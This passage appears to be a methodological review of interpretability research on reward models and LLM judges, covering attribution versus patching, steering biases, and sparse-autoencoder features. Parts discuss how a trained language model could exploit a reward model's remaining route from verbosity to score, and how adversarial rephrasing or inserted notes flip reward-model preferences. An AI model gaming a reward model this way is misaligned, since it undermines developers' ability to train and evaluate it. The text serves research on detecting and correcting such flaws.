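r = w·e + (w·a₀ + w·m₀) + … + (w·a₃₁ + w·m₃₁) + b.

The equation has 64 terms besides w·e and b, one for each attention or MLP component. To explain why answer A outscored answer B, one subtracts B's equation from A's. The constant b cancels, and the last MLP's contribution to the gap is w·m₃₁(A) − w·m₃₁(B).

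The real model also divides h by a measure of its overall size, s, before applying w, so the score is closer to r = (w·h)/s + b. If s stays at its value from that run, each term is divided by s and the split is still exact. But s depends on every component, so removing one changes the contributions of all the others. Nadaf's library omits the rescaling when it computes contributions but includes it when it computes actual scores.

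### Where attribution and patching disagree

Attribution traces Skywork's reward signal to the last three MLPs. Nadaf ranked the components by the size of their contributions on pairs of answers testing helpfulness, safety and correctness. The MLP in layer 31 was among the top ten for at least 99 percent of the pairs in each category. The layer 31 MLP also dominated in ArmoRM, although the components ranked below it varied more.

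Nadaf then patched all 64 components, one at a time, on one pair from each category. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest contributions came from the MLPs in layers 31, 30 and 29, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. But the largest patching effects were in the first two layers, at 30.31 points for the MLP in layer 0, 11.53 for the MLP in layer 1 and 6.09 for the attention in layer 0. Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. For the correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention in layers 11, 9 and 14.

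A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the components in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The average over the three pairs was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, and four of the six correlations were negative. The ArmoRM contributions are approximate because Nadaf had to average that model's 19 objective directions into one. Attribution was therefore not a useful guide to which components would matter most when patched.

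Such a gap can arise because later layers process what earlier layers write. Suppose layer 2 writes a signal at right angles to w, and layer 30 reads that signal and adds 3 points. Layer 2's contribution is 0 and layer 30's is 3, but removing either one lowers the score by 3 points. Ahmad and colleagues note that the language-model equivalent of attribution gets worse with distance from the output.

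Redundancy can make a removal experiment understate a component's contribution. Suppose a component in layer 28 adds x = 2 points to the score, and a component in layer 30 adds max(0, 2 − x). In the intact model, the layer 30 component adds nothing. If a researcher removes the layer 28 component, x falls to 0 and the layer 30 component adds 2 points. The score stays the same, so the removal has an effect of 0 even though the removed component had contributed 2 points.

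Researchers have seen this in language models and call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to have more influence on the output, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by subtraction. If an attention head (one of several units within an attention layer) directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's advantage, but removing it lowers that advantage by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

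Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components do not switch on in response to damage. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. They then weakened and reversed those neurons' signal in steps. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those pushed against it, as they already did in the undamaged model. They had selected components that write words about truth or falsity, so the share may differ elsewhere.

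If a neuron adds 5 points to the score and another component responds by subtracting 2, removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3. Attribution measures the neuron's own contribution, which is 5, while ablation measures its net effect, which is 3, so both results are correct.

### Why patching can mislead

Nadaf attributes the weak patching effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, but redundancy cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layer can compensate for it. Replacing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers.

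Some of the disagreement between attribution and patching may also come from the patching procedure rather than from Skywork. Nadaf's library copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops where the shorter text ends. If the rejected answer is shorter, the patch never reaches the last token of the preferred answer, where the model computes the score. Changing the last MLP at any other token has no effect on the score. If the rejected answer is longer, the last token of the preferred answer receives an activation from the middle of the rejected answer.

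The large effects in the early layers are also suspicious. Patching the MLP in layer 0 changed the score by 30.31 points, but the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in that category was only 6.4. A patch that made the preferred answer look like the rejected one should change the score by about the gap between them. An effect nearly five times the average gap suggests that the model was processing something unlike either answer. Layer 0 is also the first layer to process the words, so damage there would probably disrupt almost any judgment.

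*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related problem. The researchers gave language models contradictory examples and looked for the attention heads that resolve the contradiction. If they had patched a head that detects the contradiction, using its activation from a consistent prompt, the model would have had nothing to resolve, and the detecting head would have looked like a resolving head. They used attribution instead because it measures what each head adds given the input it actually receives.

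Tests of whole circuits have the same weakness. Researchers usually replace the signals outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still produces the same output. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on four language tasks. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits, the circuit that did better on the score commonly used to choose between them was worse at reproducing the model's answers.

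The score's error rate depended heavily on the type of replacement. On a task about comparing years, using edited versions of a published circuit, the score was wrong for 4.4 percent of pairs when activations from other prompts replaced the originals, and for 53.4 percent when zeros did. Geng and colleagues then restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the score had been wrong, and the result reversed in 96 of them. However, they had selected those cases, and their measure of how well a circuit reproduced the model's answers also relied on replaced signals.

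Patching is better evidence than attribution for an effect claim because it changes the model. A rater should check that the patch reached the token where the model computes the score, that the size of the effect is plausible, and that a different replacement gives a similar result.

### How often papers claim too much

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026. For each of 186 claims, they recorded which level of the causal ladder the method could support and which level the wording implied. They classed "predicts" and "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" and "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

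In 53.5 percent of the claims that could be scored, the wording implied a higher level than the method supported (95 percent interval roughly 44 to 63 percent), usually because a patching result was described in counterfactual language. In 12.4 percent, the wording was two levels too high, typically because a paper used a probe and then said that the model "encodes" something. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so a lack of space doesn't explain it.

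This figure is uncertain because the papers were not a random sample and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding with some human checking. When seven language models each recoded the claims from a fixed prompt, the rate ranged from 34 to 66 percent. Their agreement on what the wording implied was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the target of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

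The result also depends heavily on how a few words are read. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but a checklist in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as an association claim. By the checklist, an author who runs a probe and writes "encodes" has not overclaimed. Joshi and colleagues state that they measured how readers could interpret the wording, not what the authors meant or whether the findings were right.

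Lin and Liu examined whether papers state the assumptions that their causal claims need. One person coded ten papers, chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation metric, such as how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output, as if it showed that the circuit was the cause, and three more partly did so. The other two kept the metric separate from the causal argument, and both were critiques of existing methods.

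Two people then coded 30 papers. Again they recorded no section on assumptions, and they judged that 19 to 26 papers had used a validation metric in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main texts had a section on assumptions, and the zero out of 30 means little. The smaller audit searched the main texts, but it covered only ten papers, which Lin and Liu had picked on purpose.

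None of these studies gives a reliable rate for the field or for work on reward models. But they give raters good reason to grade the claim an experiment can support rather than the one stated in the paper's abstract.

### When a method works without a guarantee

Some researchers think identifiability matters much less than this suggests. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and co-authors to judge interpretability methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, if a method works, researchers don't need to prove that its explanation is the only one. Méloux and colleagues also accept that several incompatible explanations may be harmless when the goal is prediction or control.

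Some uses of a predictor don't require proof that its directions are unique. The predictor that Xu and colleagues built only has to flag answers that a judge is about to underrate, and they tested it on that task. Proof of uniqueness would add little when the predictor is used on answers similar to those they tested.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the tested cases doesn't show when a method will stop working. They point to edits of language models that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of text. For example, two directions may predict length equally well on the test answers, but only one may still predict it on answers full of computer code. With an identifiability result, the researcher knows which assumption to check before relying on the method in a new setting.

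This objection is especially strong for reward models, because training a language model changes the answers the reward model has to score. If an edit to the reward model blocked one route from length to score but left another open, the language model could learn to exploit the open one, even though the edit had worked on every benchmark answer. Nadaf leaves a test of this to future work. It would involve editing a reward model so that it stops rewarding verbosity in a probe, training a language model against it, and checking whether verbosity still raises the score.

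An identifiability guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and Joshi and colleagues concede that guarantees for counterfactual claims are exceptionally hard to obtain. They also note that a method can recover a feature uniquely without showing that the model uses it. A developer who cannot get a guarantee can still run Nadaf's proposed experiment, which tests the edit on the answers that training produces.

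## Risk of bias in probing and steering studies

Patching and steering studies start with a rating of high as evidence for an effect, as randomised trials do in medicine. A rater then lowers the rating if the design could have biased the result. Researchers looking for a direction in a reward model can introduce bias if they use contrast pairs that differ in more than one way, select examples by outcome, choose the layer and steering strength using the test data, skip the comparison with random directions, or push activations outside their normal range.

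### Contrast pairs that differ in more than one thing

A direction found by subtracting one group's average activation from another's includes everything that separates the two groups on average. If the long answers in a study also have more bullet points and examples, the "length direction" includes those differences too, and steering along it could raise the score because of any of the three.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that steering a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against sycophancy also made it agree less with true statements. Sycophancy here means agreeing with whatever the user thinks. To find a direction for it, Buchan had the model read users' opinions on 25 topics and say whether it agreed, then computed the difference between its average activations before agreeing and before disagreeing. Steering towards disagreement at layer 8 cut agreement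 by 89 percent on topics where the model had previously agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better. But it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20 percent. With a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with true statements fell from 100 to 70 percent.

The two groups differed in every kind of agreement, so the direction was not specific to sycophancy. A test on false statements alone would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. Similarly, a researcher who claims to have found a direction for unnecessary length in a grader should also test it on answers that need to be long.

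### Selecting examples by outcome

Suppose adding a note to the end of 100 answers changes a judge's scores at random, raising half by one point and lowering half by one point, so that the average effect is zero. A researcher keeps only the 50 answers that lost a point and averages the changes in the judge's activations. The result is likely to be a direction associated with lower scores, and steering along it may well lower the scores of other answers. This steering effect would be real even though the judge has no bias against the note.

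Selection also inflates the apparent size of a bias. In this example, the average change among the selected answers is −1 instead of 0.

### Choosing the layer and strength on the test data

An 8-billion-parameter model typically has 32 layers, so a researcher with three ways of computing a direction has 96 settings to try, even at a single steering strength. If none of them had any effect and the results were independent, the best of the 96 would still average about 2.5 standard errors above zero, enough to pass a conventional significance test. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Researchers can avoid it by choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

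### No comparison with random directions

A large enough push in any direction may disturb a model. To rule this out as the cause of a steering effect, researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length.

This is an easy test to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the reward direction (1 divided by the square root of 4,096), so adding it at the last layer barely moves the score. Of the six concept directions that Nadaf tested in Skywork, even the least aligned had a cosine of 0.245, about 16 times as large. Beating random directions shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that the direction means what its label says. Directions fitted in the same way to a different property, or to the same texts with shuffled labels, make a harder comparison. (Sparse autoencoders need random baselines of their own.)

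### Pushing activations outside their normal range

During training, a model's later layers process only activations from real text. If a researcher adds a very large vector to the activations, those layers receive inputs unlike any they saw in training, and the resulting score may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary answers.

Nadaf's library checks whether patched activations are unusual, based on the 2025 paper *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. The check uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of ordinary ones, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The library flags any patch with a distance above 2, and treats a flagged patch as harmful if it also changes the score by at least a tenth of the original gap between the two answers.

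A cut-off of 2, which is sensible for a single number, is too low for a vector of 4,096 numbers. If ordinary activations were normally distributed in that many dimensions, a typical one would lie about 64 units from the average, so the check, applied literally, would flag almost everything. It would be better to base the cut-off on the distances of ordinary activations that were not used to compute the average.

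Researchers more often check whether the output still looks normal. In Buchan's experiment, more than 88 percent of replies were valid at steering strengths up to 2, and fewer than 68 percent were at strength 4. This check catches a complete breakdown, but a model can produce normal-looking output from abnormal activations. It is useless for a reward model, which returns a number however abnormal its activations are.

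### When a dose-response line is only arithmetic

Skywork's dose-response lines would be straight whatever the added vectors stood for, if the vectors entered at the last layer. Adding v to the final activations h at strength α gives a score of

r(α) = w·(h + αv) + b = r(0) + α(w·v).

Suppose the reward direction is w = (0.5, 1, 0.2), the steering vector is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and an answer scores 0.7 without steering. Each unit of steering strength adds w·v = 0.3 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.46 to the score, so strengths of −1, 1 and 2 give scores of 0.24, 1.16 and 1.62. This linear relationship can be calculated without running the steered model.

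If v has length 1, w·v equals the length of w times the cosine between w and v, so slope divided by cosine should be the same for every concept. The final rescaling changes this ratio but keeps it roughly the same across concepts, provided the added vector is small compared with h. Nadaf's results give the following ratios.

| Concept | Cosine with reward direction (Skywork) | Slope (Skywork) | Slope ÷ cosine (Skywork) | Slope ÷ cosine (ArmoRM) |
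|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.08 |

Nadaf does not state which layer received the vectors in this experiment, so the explanation is an inference. The library uses the final layer by default, and the nearly constant ratio is further evidence that the vectors were added there. If they had been added earlier, the remaining layers would have transformed each one differently, and there would be no reason to expect the six ratios to agree. In ArmoRM the ratio varies by a factor of two, which is unsurprising because ArmoRM has no single reward direction.

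If the inference is right, Skywork's straight lines add no evidence beyond the cosines, and a rater should not raise the evidence grade because of them. The cosines are modest. Nadaf describes Skywork's reward signal as containing a "near-pure linear copy" of the agreement direction, but a cosine of 0.340 means that only about 12 percent of the reward direction's squared length lies along the agreement direction. Confidence and hedging may both overlap with the reward direction because the positive examples in their contrast pairs shared another trait, such as being better written.

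A dose-response experiment is more informative if the steering vector is added at an earlier layer, because the later layers then have to turn it into a change in score.

### Steering biased judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected answers from six models. They then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each of seven biases. For example, the favourable version might say that 96 percent of reviewers had rated the answer highly, and the unfavourable version that only 19 percent had. For another bias, they attributed the answer to GPT-4 or to the much older GPT-2. Seven judges scored the results. The unfavourable versions lowered every judge's average score, by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). The favourable versions had little effect overall.

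The researchers studied activations in three open judges, but the detailed steering and prediction results come from one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. They avoided several common flaws. For four of the seven biases, they only added a label or note and left the answer unchanged. They chose layers and strengths on one set of questions and tested the forward steering on another. They also compared each of the six strongest settings with five random directions of the same length. The bias directions had about 6 to 11 times the effect of the random ones, so "order of magnitude" in the text is a slight overstatement.

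Because random directions are a weak control, Xu and colleagues also tested each bias with the directions for other biases. These had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of random directions, but at most half the effect of the bias's own direction. The researchers concluded that the biases share some structure and that each also has some of its own.

The part that the directions share may represent the presence of a note rather than a general bias. In the swap test, the unfavourable versions for all four biases ended the answer with a note in square brackets, and the original answers had no note. The scores give this explanation some support, because even a note saying that most reviewers liked the answer lowered Llama's score by 0.46 points on average, compared with 1.56 for a note saying that few did. Adding a neutral note to the original answers would have separated the effect of having a note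 from the effect of what it said.

The lower scores may also not be biased at all, since a poor rating from earlier reviewers could be useful information. Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare 250 pairs for each of four kinds of note, and the students rated the two versions as equally good. But the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answers were the same, while a judge saw only one. The printed prompts also have a slot for the answer but none for the question, although the paper's definition of a judge includes both. If the judges were not given the question, they had little to assess besides the answer's presentation, and the notes may have influenced them more than they would in ordinary use.

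### Fitting the direction to strong reactions

The most serious risk of bias in Xu and colleagues' study comes from how they selected examples. To find a direction for an unfavourable cue, they kept only answers whose score fell by at least 2 points. For some methods, they also required the answer's activations to have moved unusually far from the baseline. For most biases, the average fall was much smaller. For example, it was 0.57 points for a note saying that nobody had reviewed the answer. The directions therefore describe the judge's strongest reactions and probably include whatever generally accompanies a falling score.

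Xu and colleagues defend this as a case-control design, in which medical researchers start with people who have a disease and look back for causes. They argue that if a note didn't change the score, there is no failure to explain. But a case-control study also needs controls, which here would be answers that carried the same note and kept their score. Comparing the two groups would show what was different when the score changed.

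Selection bias matters most for the reverse steering. Xu and colleagues subtracted each direction from biased answers and removed 52 to 62 percent of the shift in scores. When they fitted the directions on four-fifths of the answers and tested them on the rest, the subtraction still removed 45 to 54 percent, so overfitting explains only a small part of the result. However, every answer in the test had already lost at least 2 points, so any direction that raises scores would appear to reduce the bias. A developer would also need to know what the edit does to answers that the judge had scored fairly.

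Forward steering is less prone to this problem because it started from unaltered answers, but it used very high strengths. The search procedure raised the strength until fewer than 93 percent of outputs were valid scores, or until steering disturbed the ranking of answers more than real cues did. It then settled near that limit. At the strongest settings, steering shifted scores 1.8 to 2.4 times as far as the real cues did. For reviewer notes, steering shifted scores by 3.43 points, compared with 1.66 for the notes themselves. Steering probably moved those activations further than any note would.

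Five of the six strongest settings also used the last layer. Adding a vector at that layer changes the judge's preference for each possible score by simple arithmetic, much as in a reward model. The swap test is also weaker there, since a swapped direction may have less effect only because it overlaps less with the weights that produce the scores.

The less dramatic results are better evidence. For reviewer notes, steering at layer 15 with a strength of 5.7 lowered scores by 1.74 points, close to the effect of the real notes, and every output was still a valid score. Arithmetic at the last layer cannot explain this result, because the effect had to pass through the second half of the network. A comparison with random directions at the same layer and strength would make the evidence stronger.

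Risk of bias therefore depends on which claim a rater is grading. It is low for the claim that these directions are sufficient to change Llama-3.1-8B's scores, which is the only kind of claim Xu and colleagues make. It is serious for the claim that reviewer notes normally lower scores through these directions.

### An uneven comparison with text

The prediction result (0.82 on unseen benchmarks, against about 0.63 from text) has a different weakness, because the gap combines the benefit of using activations with the benefit of training. Xu and colleagues trained their predictor on examples of this judge lowering its score, while the text predictor, GPT-4o-mini, received only a prompt.

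A trained text predictor might have done much better by recognising the cue. Unfavourable reviewer notes lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points on average, while an emotional tone lowered it by 0.07, so knowing only the type of cue helps a lot in predicting whether the score will fall. The unseen benchmarks contained new questions but the same seven types of cue.

Predicting this judge's errors worked almost as well without the bias directions. On the full test set, a predictor that used the main patterns of variation in the activations scored 0.837, and one that used the bias directions scored 0.854. Activations clearly help to predict the errors, but this result is weak evidence that the fitted directions are especially useful for doing so.

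### Controlling for surface cues

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examines whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still has the information needed for the right one. The paper distinguishes three claims: that the information can be decoded, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. It makes only the first two claims.

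The main test uses LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the answer that looks better is actually worse. Fifty judge models matched the human labels 45.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on the same models' activations matched them 84.6 percent of the time. The probes may have merely learned to choose the shorter answer, a rule that is right 79.9 percent of the time on this benchmark.

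Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training their probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6 percent, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7 percent. Surface cues thus accounted for nearly half of the probes' original advantage over the shuffled control. The rest could reflect information about quality or surface features that nobody measured.

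Mukherjee and Sitaram also report that, across eight benchmarks, probes improved most on the judge's verdict where length predicted the human label well, and hardly at all where it didn't. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probes did slightly worse than running the judge on both orders of the answers and averaging. They suggest using the accuracy of a length-only classifier to decide when a probe is worth training. But the probes in this comparison could use length themselves, which would produce the same pattern. On RewardBench 2, where a length-only classifier reached 96 percent accuracy, the probes beat the shuffled control by only 8.6 percentage points after the surface features were removed.

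Probes also gave no advantage on two benchmarks in which the judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, reasoning that there is no second answer whose length or position could mislead the judge. The result supports their explanation less than it seems to, because the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.006 on one benchmark and 0.013 on the other), and the probes' scores had almost none either. With 80 human ratings per benchmark, it is hard to tell whether the judges lacked the information or the ratings were too noisy to predict.

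Their comparisons with other methods are fairer than the text baseline in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, because each trained method received the same 256 human labels. On three benchmarks, the judges' verdicts averaged 55.0 percent accuracy and the probes 63.4 percent. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights was more accurate, at 72.4 percent, but the probes left the judge unchanged.

To test their causal claims, Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 judges. In one experiment, they patched in activations from the same pair of answers in the opposite order, so the replacements at least came from ordinary inputs. In another, removing the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced the bias by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random heads. Projecting out a length direction changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but did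 not improve agreement with human labels.

A check with random components also revealed an error in their own work. They had initially found a correlation of about 0.97 between attribution and causal effect in reward models, which would have contradicted Nadaf's finding that attribution is a poor guide to causal effect. The check showed that this correlation was an artefact, and the corrected figure was 0.32.

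## Sparse autoencoder features and the random baseline

Mukherjee and Sitaram found their error by repeating an analysis with random components. A similar check matters even more for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers use them to name individual features and say how each one affects a score. An SAE produces features whether or not the model uses them.

### Splitting a reward into features

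An SAE has two parts. The encoder reads an activation vector h and gives each feature on its list a strength f, which is zero for most features. The decoder stores a direction d for each feature and rebuilds h by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c,

where c is a constant vector. Training keeps the rebuilt vector close to h while allowing only a few features to be active at once. If h is the vector that enters a reward model's scoring layer, taking the dot product with the reward direction w gives

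r ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + (w·c + b).

Each f(w·d) term is one feature's contribution. The earlier example had w = (0.5, 1, 0.2), b = 0.1 and h = (2, −1, 3), which gave a score of 0.7. Suppose c is zero and the SAE finds three active features.

| Feature | Strength f | Direction d | w·d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked steps | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Polite phrases | 3.5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.76 | 2.66 |
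| Insults | 3 | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | −3.00 |

Adding b brings the total to 0.76. The rebuilt vector, (2, −0.9, 2.8), differs slightly from h, and the missing part accounts for the remaining −0.06.

A different list of features can fit just as well. If we replace the first direction with (0.8, 0, 0.6), strengths of 2.5, 1.875 and 2.125 rebuild h exactly, and the contributions become 1.30, 1.43 and −2.13. Polite phrases now add about half as much as before, although the reward model has not changed. So contributions that add up to the score are not evidence that the model computes the score from those features.

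Like attribution, the formula misses effects that pass through later layers, so a researcher has to use ablation for features found before the last layer.

### What researchers found in reward models

An early attempt in 2024 used a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J. The researchers trained SAEs at six layers, estimated how much each of some 32,000 features per layer affected the score, and removed the top 300 one at a time. Removing a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The researchers also edited the text based on other features. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

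Removing the matching features usually closed only part of the gap. The researchers did not compare their features with random ones, or with the simpler method of reading high-scoring answers and guessing what they had in common. But they tested the phrases by editing the text, so their finding about the phrases holds even if the features mean nothing.

In *SAFER*, researchers used features to sort training data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs related to safety, and placed an SAE with 16,384 features three-quarters of the way through each model. They gave each feature a contrast score,

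s = (p − q) / (p + q + C),

where p is the feature's total activation on preferred answers, q is its total on rejected answers, and C is the average of p + q across features. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got full marks.

The labels are not always reliable. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature's contrast score was +0.59, so it was more active on the preferred, safer answers. It may respond to refusals that mention harmful subjects.

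To test the features, the researchers used them to choose training pairs, swapped the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs, and trained new reward models. The smaller model originally scored 92.30 percent on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and 89.39 percent on the chat part. The table shows its scores after they swapped 5 percent of the labels.

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety (%) | Chat (%) |
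|---|---|---|
| At random | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| By the gap between the two answers' scores | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| By SAE features | 71.76 | 91.34 |

The features clearly helped to find pairs that matter specifically for safety, but the evidence that they can also improve a model is weaker. Deleting the 4 percent of pairs that the features ranked lowest raised safety accuracy to 94.20 percent. But swapping 0.5 percent of labels at random, which should not help, also raised it, to 93.24 percent. Two tables in the paper give different safety scores, 93.38 and 92.86, for what appears to be the same model after deleting 8 percent.

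In *SAFER*, GPT-4o rated the 100 features with the highest contrast as more relevant to safety than 100 picked at random from the same SAE. This shows that the ranking works, but not that training the SAE mattered, because both sets of features came from a trained SAE. *SAFER* did not repeat the label-swapping experiment with an SAE whose directions were random.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built SAE features into the reward model. They trained an SAE on activations from halfway through a Llama-3 model, discarded the later layers, and attached a scoring layer to the features. They then froze the encoder and trained the rest on preference data. The score is exactly the sum of each feature's strength times its weight.

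Zhang and colleagues' 4.3-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a 7.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. When they replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, which suggests that training the encoder improved accuracy. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a random baseline in its main results. It doesn't show that training made the features more meaningful, because they did not label the random layer's features or test edits to them.

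They also tested whether they could control the scores by multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and barely changed for everything else. But in a weighted sum, increasing a positive weight must raise the score of every answer on which the feature is active. The "everything else" group mixed bad answers to safety questions with all the unrelated answers, so a rise in the bad answers' scores would be hard to see. A better test would count how often the good answer beats the bad one before and after the change.

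### Detecting and correcting reversed preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, covers four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers altered pairs of answers until the model reversed a correct preference. In one method, GPT-4o rephrased the words that most affected the score. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. On a set of questions about harmlessness, rephrasing reversed 41.0 percent of the correct preferences of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the added notes reversed 36.0 percent.

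The researchers then trained an SAE at layer 12, averaged each feature's strength over the answer, and trained a small classifier to recognise altered pairs. For rephrased pairs, the classifier was 94.6 percent accurate with SAE features and 50.9 percent, about chance, with raw activations. They concluded that the SAE separates stable and unstable features, which are mixed together in the raw activations.

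The gain could also come from the order of the calculations. The encoder works only from the raw activations, so it cannot add information about any token, but it sets negative values to zero before averaging across tokens. Suppose a raw value is +1 on one token and −1 on the next. The average is 0, the same as if both values had been 0. With negatives set to zero first, the averages are 0.5 and 0, and a classifier can tell the two cases apart. An encoder with random weights would have the same advantage. The main results compare SAE features only with raw activations, so they can't show how much of the gain came from learned features.

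The classifier also seems to have learned the style of the alterations. Its accuracy fell from 94.6 to 72.5 percent when Claude did the rephrasing instead of GPT-4o, and from 93.9 to 83.1 percent on notes with new wording.

To correct the Skywork model's scores, the researchers first tried suppressing the 200 features that the alterations had activated most. This restored 29.5 percent of the preferences reversed by rephrasing, but it also reversed 14.2 percent of those on unaltered pairs. The model had got every altered pair in the test wrong, and the rephrasing stopped as soon as the preference flipped, so the two scores in many pairs were probably close. Almost any disturbance would have flipped some of these preferences back. A trained correction based on all the features did better on the added notes, restoring 81.3 percent of preferences while leaving 96.1 percent of unaltered pairs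 correct.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* hypothesises in its conference abstract that reliance on unstable features causes the reversals, and the full paper's conclusion claims to have shown this. The experiments support the hypothesis but don't establish it, because a feature that becomes active when an answer is altered may reflect the alteration without causing the change in score.

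### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good benchmark results show that an SAE has learned real features. They first created artificial data with known features by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding about 20 of them together to make each data point. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features.

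In the more realistic version, some directions appeared far more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, even though the SAEs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. It recovered 43 percent of the directions in this version and 99.9 percent when every direction was equally common. *SAFER* used TopK, as did Zhang and colleagues, so the 7 to 9 percent figure doesn't apply directly to their work.

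Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, each feature has a random direction that never changes, and the encoder learns when to activate it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
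- In the frozen encoder version, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.

Three benchmarks besides reconstruction accuracy compare the best partly random SAEs with trained ones. For interpretability, one language model describes a feature, and a second uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, and the scores were 0.69 for the partly random SAEs and 0.72 for the trained ones. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

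The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google.

| Version | Variation reproduced | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
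| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version, which did best on editing, is also less random than it sounds, because training could still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction that training favours. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Among the versions with random encoders, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

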